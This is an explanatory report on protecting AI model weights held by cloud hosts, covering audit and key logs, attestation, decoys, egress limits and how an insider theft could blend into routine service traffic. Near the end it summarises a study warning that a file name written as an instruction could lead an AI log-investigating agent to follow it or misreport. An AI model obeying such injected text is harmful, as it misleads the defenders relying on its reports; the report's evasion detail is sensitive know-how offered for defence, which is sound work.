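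In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic could not keep this commitment. He wrote that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and he saw no exception for those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He inferred that many ordinary data centres held Claude's weights, because Claude was available in many of these companies' regions. He argued that a team with a senior executive's approval could get physical access to a machine and extract the weights. The team could also alter the access logs, and Anthropic would have little way to notice.

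Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners.

The argument then shifted to who counted as an "insider". In May 2025 Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard, whom it defined as people with access to "systems that process model weights". Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic took this to include people at partner companies, which would put Habryka's scenario outside the commitment. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked understood insiders to be Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people on Karnofsky's reading, instead of 50 to 100.

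Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners were authorised to access the weights. He had associated the term with authorised access to the weights themselves, and conceded that he did not know why the policy referred to the systems. He promised to press for clearer wording in the next edition. Habryka's reading of the text is stronger, but Karnofsky's point about risk still holds, because someone who can log in to a machine may be unable to get a terabyte of weights out of it.

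Anthropic has since replaced the wording that Habryka and Karnofsky disputed. In the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2026, it calls the policy a "voluntary framework".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in their 2025 versions, also call for stronger security as models become more dangerous. Google differs from the other two companies when it offers Gemini on its own cloud, because it is then both developer and host and can investigate a read of the weights without asking anyone else for the log.

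### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known standard for this problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should withstand. Its advice to developers includes keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and using hardware that protects the weights even while a program is using them.

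RAND addressed this advice to AI developers, so a developer that follows it has to get the same measures from every company that hosts its model. Mantle has no login tools, which fits the advice to limit people's access to the weights. The advice to limit copies is harder to follow when one model is sold in many regions on three clouds, because every region that runs the model needs the weights.

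RAND's text also leaves open the dispute over whether insiders include a cloud host's staff. A reader who searched it in the discussion of Habryka's post found that SL3 aims to reduce threats from insiders, "e.g., company employees". The "e.g." means that insiders could include a host's staff, but nearly all the other passages mention only employees. A developer that claims to meet SL3 should therefore state whether it counts the people who run its hosts' data centres as insiders.

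### Relying on the host to detect and report a theft

A model deployment account may well be a safer place for weights than Larch's own account. Larch's engineers, backup service and malware scanner all have reasons to read larch-weights, and any of them could make a mistake. A deployment account exists to run models, so far fewer people and programs should need access to it. AWS employs more security specialists than Larch could, and may have better records than Larch could keep, as it did in the AppSync case.

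A theft of OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights from Bedrock would damage Amazon's investments as well as its reputation. SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, announced plans to invest another $35 billion, and is a major shareholder in Anthropic.

Outsiders can still get into an account that has few human users. Unit 42's researchers copied models out of Google's tenant projects by deploying a malicious model, without help from Google's staff.

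The Storm-0558 case is more troubling for developers. The State Department used its own log to catch that intrusion before Microsoft did, and a developer with no log of access to its hosted copy cannot detect a theft of its weights that way. If AWS's monitoring missed a theft, Larch would probably learn of it only when the model turned up elsewhere.

The provider also has to report what it finds. If it discovers a theft, it has to tell a business partner about its own failure, perhaps before it knows how the thief got in. Even after Storm-0558 came to light, Microsoft first gave the Commerce Department the wrong date for the department's losses. Unless the contract sets a deadline, the developer has little control over when the provider tells it about a theft or how much the provider discloses.

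Habryka's scenario is the extreme case, in which the host itself steals the weights. He estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak objected on Twitter that an attempt would be a serious crime and permanently damage the company. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose executives committed emissions fraud with less to gain.

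Hodak is probably right that no such team is at work, and a single dishonest employee or an outside intruder is a more likely thief. But a developer could not use the host's log to rule out any of them without trusting the host to have kept it honestly. Larch has no deployment-account log files with signatures it could check.

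## Encryption-key logs and records of access by provider staff

Cloud storage services encrypt the files they hold, so a program that reads larch-weights also needs a key. If Larch controls that key, the log of the key's use is a second record of reads, and it can cover copies in an account that AWS operates. Cloud providers also record what their staff do with customers' data, but those records omit most actions by service identities.

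### Two keys for one file

In envelope encryption, a data key encrypts the file and a master key encrypts the data key. With simplified names, AWS gives the method as:

encrypted file = Encrypt(data key, file)

encrypted data key = Encrypt(master key, data key)

S3 stores the encrypted file with its encrypted data key, which is safe because the data key can't be decrypted without the master key. The master key stays in AWS's key service, KMS, inside hardware that never releases it unencrypted. Reading the file therefore requires a request to KMS to decrypt the data key, which CloudTrail can record.

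Larch gets this record only if it selects KMS encryption for the bucket. Since January 2023, AWS has encrypted every new S3 object automatically, but by default it uses keys that S3 manages, without KMS. Larch should also create the master key itself, so that it can decide who may use the key and can disable it.

Larch should identify the key by its full ARN. If a partner uploads a file and gives only the key's short name, KMS looks up that name in the partner's account and may encrypt the file with the partner's key. The partner would then control the key and presumably receive the record of its use.

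With server-side encryption, S3 decrypts the file for any reader with permission to read the object and use the key. A backup service with both permissions receives usable weights, no matter who caused it to request them. The encryption adds a permission check and a log entry but does not solve the confused-deputy problem.

### One read and its decryption entry

Suppose Ana takes on the model-loader role and downloads part-01 from a bucket with KMS encryption:

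1. Ana's program sends S3 a GetObject request, and S3 checks whether model-loader may read the file.
2. S3 sends the encrypted data key to KMS in a Decrypt request. This is a forward access session, so AWS also checks whether model-loader may use the master key.
3. KMS decrypts the data key and returns it to S3.
4. S3 decrypts the file, sends it to Ana's program, and removes the data key from memory as soon as possible.

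CloudTrail can record the GetObject request and the Decrypt request as separate entries. AWS publishes a sample of a Decrypt entry for a role that read an encrypted log file. Abridged and adapted to Larch's role and file, it reads:

```
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "sessionContext": {"sessionIssuer": {
      "arn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/model-loader"
    }},
    "invokedBy": "AWS Internal"
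  },
  "eventName": "Decrypt",
  "sourceIPAddress": "AWS Internal",
  "requestParameters": {"encryptionContext": {
    "aws:s3:arn": "arn:aws:s3:::larch-weights/part-01.safetensors"
  }},
  "managementEvent": true
}
```

Decrypt is a management event, so it appears in Event history by default, unlike GetObject. If Larch suspected a theft but had never turned on data events, it could still find out which role caused each file to be decrypted, and when.

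AWS describes how a customer, Simon Data, searched its CloudTrail logs for Decrypt requests and found which of its S3 objects had recently been read by programs.

The Decrypt entry lacks other details that a GetObject entry contains. Because S3 sent the request to KMS, the invokedBy and address fields contain only "AWS Internal". If SageMaker read the file through a service role, the GetObject entry should name SageMaker, but the Decrypt entry might name only the role. The Decrypt entry also doesn't show how much data S3 sent or where it went.

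The file's name comes from the labels in the encryption context. S3 uses the object's ARN as a label by default, and a service can add its own when it writes a file. In AWS's sample, CloudTrail had added the ARN of the trail that produced the log file. That label appears again when the role reads the file, because KMS requires the original labels for decryption. The extra label shows where the file came from, but not whom the reader was working for.

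A Decrypt entry also does not always record a read. A program that uploads a file in parts needs permission to decrypt as well as encrypt, so uploading a 17 GB file of weights may create Decrypt entries. Larch should compare the time of an unfamiliar entry with the times of its uploads before treating the entry as evidence of theft.

### Bucket Keys and keys held in memory

Normally S3 contacts KMS each time a program requests an encrypted object. Copying a model stored as 96 files would therefore leave at least 96 Decrypt entries, each with a file's name. KMS charges for these requests, so AWS offers S3 Bucket Keys, which can cut the cost by up to 99%.

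When S3 Bucket Keys are on, KMS issues a key for the whole bucket, and S3 keeps it for a limited time. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, the Decrypt log entry then contains the bucket's name instead of the file's, and further reads while S3 still has the key produce no request to KMS and therefore no entry.

S3 fetches the key at least once for each requester, and it treats different roles or accounts as different requesters. If a thief used a role that had never read the bucket, Larch would see an entry for that role. But a thief who used model-loader soon after a server had loaded the weights might copy all 96 files without creating a new entry.

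S3 also doesn't check the key's policy again for those further reads. If Larch responded to a suspected theft by removing model-loader from the key's policy, S3 might keep decrypting files for that role until the bucket-level key expired. Larch should also remove the role's permission to read the bucket.

AWS designed Bucket Keys for programs that read millions or billions of objects. A model usually consists of far fewer, larger files, so using Bucket Keys would save Larch little and remove most of a useful record. Simon Data chose to use them, for good reasons. It searched for frequently read objects to move to Bucket Keys, after which its key log would contain far less about those objects.

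Other services hold keys in memory too. SQS, AWS's service for passing messages between programs, reuses a data key for five minutes by default, and customers can extend this to 24 hours. When an encrypted disk is attached to a virtual machine, the machine's host obtains the data key and keeps it until the disk is detached. If model-loader copies the weights to such a disk, the key log can show when the machine got access to the disk, but not when a program later read the weights from it.

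### Standing grants

Users and services can permit the use of a KMS key by creating a grant, without changing the key's policy. AWS says its services commonly create a grant on a user's behalf, use it for one task and then retire it. Some grants last much longer, including those for models on Bedrock.

If the bank imports its fine-tuned model under its own key, Bedrock creates a primary grant that, according to AWS, lasts as long as the model is in use. Bedrock uses this grant to create short-lived secondary grants for importing the model and running it on demand.

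AWS's *Encryption of custom models* includes a log entry for the creation of a primary grant. The entry gives the role and session name of the user whose work led to the grant, identifies Bedrock as the service that requested it, and lists Decrypt among the operations Bedrock may now perform. If an employee imports a model in March, the bank can therefore probably identify the employee from the log entry for the grant.

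The record of a reload in June would contain less. AWS does not appear to publish a sample log entry for Bedrock's later Decrypt requests, but it does publish samples for CloudTrail using a customer's key under CloudTrail's own name. Those entries have the identity type AWSService and list no user. If Bedrock's entries are similar, the bank would see that Bedrock used the key but not who caused the request.

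Even so, the bank can see what happens to the copy in AWS's account only through these entries. The bank owns the key, and AWS says CloudTrail records all calls to KMS, including those from AWS services.

A Decrypt entry in the key log doesn't always mean that someone read the weights. For models that customers tune within Amazon Bedrock, AWS stores a piece of encrypted text beside the model and decrypts it to check whether a user has access to the key. A user who only sends the model a prompt may therefore cause a Decrypt entry.

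With a customer-owned key, the bank can also end Bedrock's access to the imported model by revoking the grant. A developer such as Larch, which sells a closed model through Bedrock, would benefit from having its own key on the copy in the model deployment account. AWS does not appear to have said publicly whether any developer has this arrangement.

Grants can also limit whom a service acts for. A grant that explicitly names a service principal must contain a SourceArn constraint, which limits the service to requests for one resource. AWS's *CreateGrant* gives an example from March 2026 in which a user named Alice lets a service use a key only for one database table. Like a source condition in a bucket policy, the constraint lets an owner infer whom the service was acting for even if a later log entry omits it.

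Larch can find out who has this kind of access without waiting for log entries. AWS's *Examining grants* shows how to list every grant on a key, with its holder and constraints. Larch should also limit who can create grants, because a user with that permission can give others the right to decrypt even if she doesn't have it herself.

### Google's reason codes

Google Cloud offers some customers a log that includes a reason for each use of a key. The feature, Key Access Justifications, works only with Assured Workloads, a product for customers with legal or regulatory requirements. Google's systems attach a code to each request to encrypt or decrypt with an enrolled key. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* defines them, and these are the main ones:

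| Reason code | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | Access by the customer's account, or work that follows indirectly from the customer's activity |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Work by Google's automated systems, such as indexing, caching and backup |
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | Help with a customer's support case |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Troubleshooting and system management by Google's staff |
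| GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT | A response by Google's staff to a suspected outage |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | A check for security, fraud, abuse or compliance |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | A legal demand for the data |
| REASON_NOT_EXPECTED | Use of a service that does not fully support the feature |
| REASON_UNSPECIFIED | No reason available, perhaps because of an error |
| CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING | Customer, automated or support access for which Google could not produce a more precise code |

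The codes for customer access and system operations also have versions that begin with "MODIFIED_". Google uses these if, in the past seven days, a Google administrator has reset the organisation's main administrative account or Google has used emergency access on something in the same project or folder. Larch might want an alarm for these versions.

Automated work doesn't always appear under GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION. If Ana starts a training job and a service agent then reads the weights, Google might classify the read as customer access because it follows from her request. Google warns that some checks of a key's condition appear as system operations even though the customer's activity caused them.

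A code gives only a category, unlike the serviceDelegationHistory field, which can identify the originator. If an attacker took over a service agent that was allowed to read part-01, the resulting request would probably have an ordinary code.

### Refusing a request for the key

Customers with the right version of Assured Workloads can choose which justification codes their keys accept. Google can enforce the policy, or the customer can keep the key outside Google Cloud with a partner. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* names Fortanix and Thales as partners that support the feature.

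With an external key, Google sends the partner's key manager a request and a reason code. If Larch's policy does not allow that code, the key manager refuses the request, and Google cannot decrypt the data key. Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies* describes how a customer selects the accepted codes. Google writes its own log entry only after the operation is complete, so the refusal has to come from the key manager or, if Google holds the key, from the policy on that key.

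Denying automated requests is rarely practical. Google Cloud warns that a service becomes unavailable if the customer denies CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS or GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION. Denying support requests only limits how much Google's staff can help with cases that need the data. Denying GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE makes outages harder for Google to repair.

Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* explains that the feature governs only the step from stored data to data in use. Weights already in a server's memory have passed that step, so a running model server could presumably continue after a key request is refused, until it next had to load them. For the same reason, a refusal cannot recover weights that a thief has already had decrypted.

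Larch may also have to accept vague reasons. According to Google Cloud's *Supported services*, a customer that relies on a service without full support for the feature must allow REASON_NOT_EXPECTED, REASON_UNSPECIFIED and CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING, or risk outages. This applies even if that service only helps to handle a request and stores none of the encrypted data.

An external key holder can therefore block Google's access, but it relies on Google to give the reason for that access. It cannot independently check that a request labelled as a system operation came from an automated system.

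### Google's and Microsoft's records of staff access

Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* includes a sample entry for a Google staff member's read of an object in Cloud Storage. The staff member worked in engineering, had a desk in the United States and made the request from Canada. The entry also lists the object's name and the support case number, but not the staff member's name.

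Google turns this log on by default for every organisation. An entry marked DATA_READ shows that the employee had permission to read customer data, but Google says it does not confirm that they did. If such an entry listed part-01, Larch would have to ask Google what had happened.

Google also logs its AI support agents in this way. Their job title is "Support Agent", and the entry gives no location. Other software is mostly absent, as the exclusions in Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* make clear. Google writes no Access Transparency entry if:

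- The law forbids Google to tell the customer.
- The customer gave the Google employee access through its own permissions policy. Ordinary audit logs cover this access if the customer has turned them on.
- The access does not target customer data, as when an employee looks up the average size of records in a database that many customers share.
- The content is only a public identifier or a resource name, such as the name of a bucket.
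- The access comes from Google's standard automated systems and code.

Of the exclusions from Google's Access Transparency logs, the one for automated systems matters most for service identities. Google checks that each automated job comes from code that several people have reviewed for security and privacy. This makes a harmful job less likely, but the customer gets no record of normal jobs. Software could therefore read a customer's data thousands of times in a year without creating an Access Transparency entry.

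Google Cloud's Access Transparency logs also omit some staff access to data in Vertex AI, according to a 2025 copy of the *Supported services* list. The list includes Cloud Storage without exceptions.

Access Approval lets customers decide in advance whether Google's staff may access their data. Larch, for instance, could allow access only for support cases that it had opened. In an emergency that meets Google's criteria, Google can approve the access automatically and log it.

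Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets a customer approve or reject a support engineer's request to see the customer's data in Azure. Microsoft makes exceptions for emergencies and legal demands. The process could not have stopped Storm-0558, because the intruders forged tokens and never requested access as support engineers.

### AWS's claim of no operator access

AWS claims that no person or service at the company can access data in use on an EC2 virtual machine (Liguori, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*). Staff maintain the underlying Nitro servers with a limited set of commands. None of these commands give access to customer data, and AWS logs their use.

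NCC reviewed this claim for AWS. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes the work as an architecture review that began in the last quarter of 2022. According to Liguori, NCC confirmed seven statements, including that employees cannot log in to the servers or put their own code on them. NCC found no gaps "as a matter of design". This is useful evidence about how AWS built the system, but a design review cannot show that every server has worked as intended since.

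AWS has commissioned further work. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) reviews how AWS keeps its staff away from customers' content in EKS, a service for running programs in containers. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a mathematical proof that one component of Nitro keeps virtual machines separate. The proof covers the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly. AWS has introduced the component on machines with its Graviton5 processors, so model servers on other machines do not yet have this protection.

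AWS lists the memory of EC2 machines, their encrypted local storage and encrypted network-attached disks as covered by these assurances, but does not list S3 buckets. If CloudFront reads larch-weights for a stranger, no AWS employee has acted, so the claim about operators can be true even though the weights have left the bucket.

### Keys released only to attested machines

Larch could protect the weights further by encrypting them before uploading them. S3 would then store a file it cannot decrypt. AWS offers software for this, which also uses envelope encryption. Larch would still need a way to give a model server the key without making it available to every service or administrator.

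Attestation can solve this by linking the key to the software on the machine. The details vary, but the exchange generally works like this:

1. Larch records a measurement, a short code computed from the software that it has approved for loading the model.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software that is actually running and signs the result.
3. The server sends the signed measurement to the key service and asks for the data key.
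4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with Larch's.
5. If they match, the key service sends the data key in a form that only that server can open.

A backup service can still copy the stored file, but it gets ciphertext, as does a stranger who misuses CloudFront or a thief with a service agent's credentials. Larch could then worry less about attributing every read of the bucket and concentrate on the much smaller number of key releases. Services that need to inspect the file's contents, such as malware scanners, would no longer work on it, but backup and replication would, because they only copy bytes.

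AWS offers attestation in Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments that share no memory with the rest of the customer's machine. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes attestable machine images, which extend attestation to whole virtual machines and can prevent a company's own engineers from accessing its data. On Google Cloud, Thales lets an external key holder limit which projects, zones and named machines can use a key when the request comes from a Confidential VM, a virtual machine with encrypted memory.

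For a large model, the protection has to cover the AI accelerator, the chip that does most of the calculations, because the decrypted weights end up in its memory. Nvidia introduced a confidential mode with its H100 chip, which can attest to its own state, and Azure and Google Cloud have offered machines that use it. OpenAI argued in 2024 that weights should stay encrypted until they reach an attested accelerator, and in 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential model servers. In these proposals, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported that its public models already ran this way. Bedrock's engine, Mantle, uses attestation, but AWS has not made clear whether developers control the release of the keys.

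Attestation shows that approved software is running, but that software may have a flaw. If Larch approved a server that could load other people's models, a harmful model like those in Unit 42's tests might read the weights after the server had decrypted them. The key log would show that the key was correctly released to an approved machine.

Attackers can also compromise the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device attached to a server's memory extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker make an unprotected machine look like an approved one. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is hard for an outside thief but easier for the cloud provider's data-centre staff, who are among the people attestation is meant to exclude.

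## Telling a theft from routine service traffic

Whatever protections Larch adds, its model servers have to load the full weights often. A thief who reads them through the same service adds a few entries to a very long log.

### One stolen copy among 500

The following example is invented. Larch's model takes up 1 TB, and SageMaker runs it on 500 servers. Each server loads the whole model once a day in pieces of 16 MB, using a service role named larch-hosting. Every piece is a separate GetObject request with its own log entry:

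1,000,000 MB ÷ 16 MB = 62,500 entries for one copy

62,500 × 500 servers = 31,250,000 entries a day

Ben, whose job includes starting servers, starts an extra one. The server loads the model like the others, and its software then sends the files to a bucket that Ben controls. The theft adds 62,500 entries, or 0.2% of the day's total.

Larch can easily afford the log. AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events that a trail delivers. At that rate, logging Ben's copy costs about six cents, and logging the routine reads costs $31.25 a day, or about $11,400 a year, before storage and analysis.

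Larch should log every read of the model, which would cost $31.25 a day. AWS's *Logging data events* explains how customers can reduce the cost by limiting the log to chosen objects. If Larch split the model into 100 equal files and logged reads of only one, it would pay about 31 cents a day and still get an entry for any theft of the whole model. But it could not tell how much a thief had taken, and a thief who skipped that file would leave no entry.

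Counting the entries does not reveal the theft, because Ben's copy produces exactly as many reads as one ordinary server start. CloudTrail Insights, an optional feature, checks for unusual numbers of requests and would cost $9.38 a day here for each type of analysis. According to AWS, it compares activity with an established pattern and adjusts for changes over time. If Ben spread the copy over 30 days, it would add about 2,083 entries a day, increasing the daily total by less than 0.01%.

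### Why the entries look alike

These are the main facts that CloudTrail should record for each piece:

| Fact in the entry | Ordinary server | Ben's server |
|---|---|---|
| Service | SageMaker | SageMaker |
| Role | larch-hosting | larch-hosting |
| Action | GetObject | GetObject |
| Bytes sent | 16 MB | 16 MB |
| Source address | A service name or "AWS Internal" | A service name or "AWS Internal" |

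S3 allows both reads because larch-hosting has permission to make them. Larch can correctly attribute every entry to SageMaker and still not know that one copy was unwanted. Even Ben's name would not show this, because starting servers is his job.

Each entry describes a single exchange between S3 and the program that requested the data, so the entries also do not show that the files went on to Ben's bucket. Ben's server sends the file elsewhere in a separate, later action, and any record of that action may belong to the receiving account.

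Some records can narrow down where the data first went, but they are least useful when an AWS service makes the request. Several of them concern VPC endpoints, which are private connections between a customer's network and an AWS service. The table draws on AWS's definitions of the fields:

| Record | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | Larch wants to know whether someone read the whole model | Larch wants to know where the data went |
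| Source address | A thief uses stolen credentials from another computer | An AWS service makes the request, so the field contains a service name or "AWS Internal" |
| VPC endpoint and its owner's account number | The request passes through a customer's endpoint, even the thief's | The request passes through an AWS service's own network |
| Details of the encrypted connection | A program connects to S3 directly | An AWS service makes the request, so CloudTrail omits the details |

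Larch could base an alarm on the last row. If only SageMaker should use larch-hosting, an entry with connection details suggests that someone took the role's credentials and used them directly. The alarm would not catch Ben, because his copy went through SageMaker.

AWS also sells, at the same price as data events, a log of network activity events, which covers requests that pass through VPC endpoints. AWS says that only the endpoint's owner receives these entries, so if a thief reads the bucket through an endpoint in another account, the thief gets the log instead of Larch. Another product, VPC Flow Logs, records traffic to and from machines in Larch's own network and could show a large transfer leaving one of them.

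### Matching reads to server starts

Larch could keep its own list of server starts and jobs and match them one-to-one with loads of the model. Suppose a thief uses stolen larch-hosting credentials to read the files without starting a server. The log contains 31,312,500 entries, enough for 501 loads, but Larch's list contains only 500 starts.

In practice the total is too imprecise to reveal a theft. If servers repeat 1% of their requests because of network errors, they add 312,500 entries, the same number that five stolen copies would add. AWS also warns that CloudTrail occasionally delivers the same event twice, though Larch can remove these duplicates because they have the same event ID.

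Larch would do better to group the reads by access key ID and match each group to one server. A thief with separately issued credentials would then produce a group with no matching server start. If the thief had copied one server's credentials, that server's group would contain two loads of the weights.

A patient thief can get around this too. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that grouping by temporary credentials splits one attacker's activity into as many groups as the attacker has sessions. A thief with 100 sessions could read 625 pieces in each, and every group would look like a server that crashed soon after it started loading the weights. Real crashes and automatic restarts missing from Larch's list would cause false alarms for the same reason.

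Callers on Google Cloud can add job names to log entries, and signed links make those names harder to fake. A signed link gives temporary access to a file, and whoever creates it must include any custom label, such as a job name, in the signature or in the link itself. Larch could therefore issue a separate link for each server start, with that start's number in it, and a thief could not use the link with a different number. This works for programs that Larch writes, but a Google service that loads the model by its own method would presumably not use the links.

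Matching misses Ben's copy because his server is on the list, so the 501 starts match the 501 loads. It also misses a thief who takes over a server that has already loaded the model and copies the weights from its memory, because that theft adds no reads. To catch Ben, Larch would have to check both that each server existed and that it was needed. Larch might compare the number of servers with the number of customer requests, but engineers also start extra servers for tests and busy periods.

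### Separate roles and copies

If a backup service also reads the model once a day, its 62,500 log entries are hard to see among those from the servers. Larch could give the backup service its own role and copy of the file. A theft through the backup role would double that copy's entries for the day from 62,500 to 125,000, which Larch would easily notice.

The same method works much less well for the servers. If Larch divided them into ten groups of 50, each with its own role and its own copy of the weights, one group would normally produce 3,125,000 entries a day. A theft through that group would add 2% instead of 0.2%. One extra server start would add the same amount, so Larch would miss Ben's copy unless the number of servers in each group rarely changed.

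Backups that fail halfway and restart would cause false alarms, as would an engineer testing whether a backup can be restored. Extra copies also give a thief more places to steal from, and RAND advises limiting their number. Separate roles don't have this drawback, and Larch could use them with a single copy if its logs reliably recorded which role made each read.

### Alerts on a new service, region or source

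An alert for the first read by a new service could catch a stranger's CloudFront distribution if Larch did not use CloudFront itself. An unfamiliar application ID exposed Storm-0558. Ben's copy would not trigger this alert, because he used the usual service in the usual region.

Ben's server is new, so an alert for new source resources might catch it if CloudTrail identified individual servers. But if Larch replaces all 500 of its servers every day, it would get 501 alerts a day, only one of them useful. Larch could watch for new groups of servers instead, but Ben could add his server to an existing group. Opening a new region or turning on a new service would also set off alerts, though Larch could check those against its own plans.

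Commercial security products also have trouble telling attacks from routine activity. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, tests these products against imitations of real attacks. It dropped one test from its 2025 round, in which an attacker changed which sign-in systems a company trusted, because legitimate administration was too hard to distinguish from the attack, as the research firm Forrester reports in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. Several of the eleven companies that took part advertised detection rates of 100%, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025), but those rates do not cover the dropped test.

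Another test contained only harmless activity, and products from three of the eleven companies blocked some of it. In the detection tests, some products raised a handful of alerts per attack and others raised hundreds. MITRE has changed its scoring to favour fewer alerts with more useful context.

### Decoy files

A decoy is a file that nobody has a legitimate reason to read, such as a fake set of weights in a bucket named larch-weights-archive. Its log might stay empty for months, so Larch could investigate every entry. The workload would depend on how often someone accessed the decoy, not on the 31.25 million routine reads.

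Ben would not touch the decoy, because his server loads the same files as every other server. The decoy would be more likely to catch an outsider who had stolen a broad role and was searching Larch's buckets for something valuable. Listing a bucket's contents shows file sizes, so a decoy of a few kilobytes would not pass for a 1 TB model.

A backup service or malware scanner that read everything in the decoy's bucket would set off a false alarm on every run. If Larch excluded the decoy from those services, a thief who could read their settings might notice the exception.

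Manivannan and Alharthi tested a decoy S3 bucket with an AI agent that investigated any access to it. They ran ten short attacks, which included listing the bucket, downloading files and deleting them. The agent fully reconstructed nine. In the tenth, the attacker waited 20 minutes between listing the bucket and downloading a file, as a real thief could easily do, and the agent treated the two actions as separate incidents.

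Log entries took about 25 seconds to arrive, and the agent finished its reports four to five minutes after the first event. The study is small, and Manivannan and Alharthi scored the results themselves. They used an AWS account with no other workloads, so no backup or scanner could have caused a false alarm. The paper gives the agent's waiting period as 15 minutes in one place and 180 seconds in another, and has placeholders instead of the AI models' names.

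The paper also warns that having an AI agent read these logs is risky. An attacker can choose a file name that reads like an instruction, and the provider copies it into the log word for word. The agent might then follow the instruction or repeat false information in its report. The paper's prototype has no defence against this.

*CLOUDBURST* (2026) tested several kinds of decoy against security scanners and scored how well each avoided detection. S3 links with built-in permission scored highest, at 0.890. Small cloud programs that sent an alert when they ran scored lowest, at 0.611, mainly because one scanner found the code that sent the alert. A thief with such a scanner could avoid the decoys that are easier to detect.

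### Limits on outgoing traffic

A language model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so Larch could limit how fast its servers send data out. Suppose each server needs 100 kilobytes a second for answers and Larch sets the limit at 200. A thief on one server could use the spare 100 kilobytes a second and would need about 116 days to send 1 TB. A thief who controlled all 500 servers could do it in less than six hours, so Larch would also need a limit on their combined rate.

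The limit works only if the stolen data has to pass through it. When CloudFront reads a bucket for a stranger, the data never enters Larch's network. Ben's server could also write to another S3 bucket over AWS's own network, and a limit on internet traffic would not slow that transfer. Larch would have to restrict which buckets its servers could write to, and it might not control every connection on servers that SageMaker manages.

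Thieves have already used this route to steal other data. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a criminal group that moved data from victims' cloud-hosted Snowflake databases directly into its own S3 buckets to avoid detection.

The same report describes a group linked to Iran that stayed in one victim's systems for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of data. Spread evenly over that time, the theft would use less than 16 kilobytes a second, well within the spare capacity of one of Larch's servers. Larch could make such a theft harder by replacing its servers often, so that the thief would have to break in again each time.

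A limit would also interfere with legitimate transfers. Larch has to send the whole 1 TB when it delivers a new version of its model to another cloud, and on a busy day the limit could slow answers to customers. Larch could exempt deliveries, but then anyone who could start a delivery could use the exemption.

### How investigators fare

No published study appears to measure how often investigators notice weights stolen through a service identity. The closest evidence comes from tests on simulated attacks and from companies that investigate real break-ins.

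*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 794 simulated alerts in AWS, based on patterns from real incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of the 475 attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the 319 false alarms. The researchers, who work at AWS, put experienced human analysts at about 85–90% for recognising attacks and 70–80% for dismissing false alarms. The human figures come from everyday operations, so the analysts and the agent did not investigate the same cases.

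Unauthorised access is the category closest to a theft of weights, since it includes attackers who take on roles and copy data from S3. In this category, the agent caught 97.3% of attacks and dismissed 76.8% of false alarms. If Larch had it investigate all 501 loads in the example, and the same rates applied, it would wrongly flag about 116 of the 500 legitimate ones. Even if it caught Ben's copy, fewer than one in 100 of its warnings would be correct. Human analysts, at 70–80%, would wrongly flag 100 to 150.

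The real result would probably be worse, because the benchmark's cases are easier. Its attacks came from a machine in a different AWS account, which could leave an unfamiliar address in the log, whereas Ben worked through SageMaker. The benchmark's designers also removed cases that left too little evidence. They made sure that investigating each false alarm would reveal clear signs of harmless intent, which the log entries for Larch's servers lack.

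The agent also found only 41.9% of the facts about unauthorised access that went beyond the original alert. (The paper gives the same figure for all attacks together, which cannot be right because every other category scored lower.) It did worst on malicious programs running inside a machine, where it found 18%. Begimher and colleagues attribute this to CloudTrail not recording what happens inside a machine. In the example, Ben's software prepares the weights for copying inside a machine, so CloudTrail would not record that step.

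Incident reports cover all kinds of intrusion, but they suggest that quiet thefts are common and often go unnoticed for a long time. Intruders targeted data in 73% of the cloud incidents that Google's investigators handled in the second half of 2025. In 45%, they had taken data without yet demanding money, so no ransom note revealed the theft. The theft of a model would probably fall into this group, because a thief who wanted to run it would have no reason to contact Larch.

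Google's incident-response company Mandiant reports in *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. The median intrusion lasted 14 days before discovery, but the median for espionage was 122 days.

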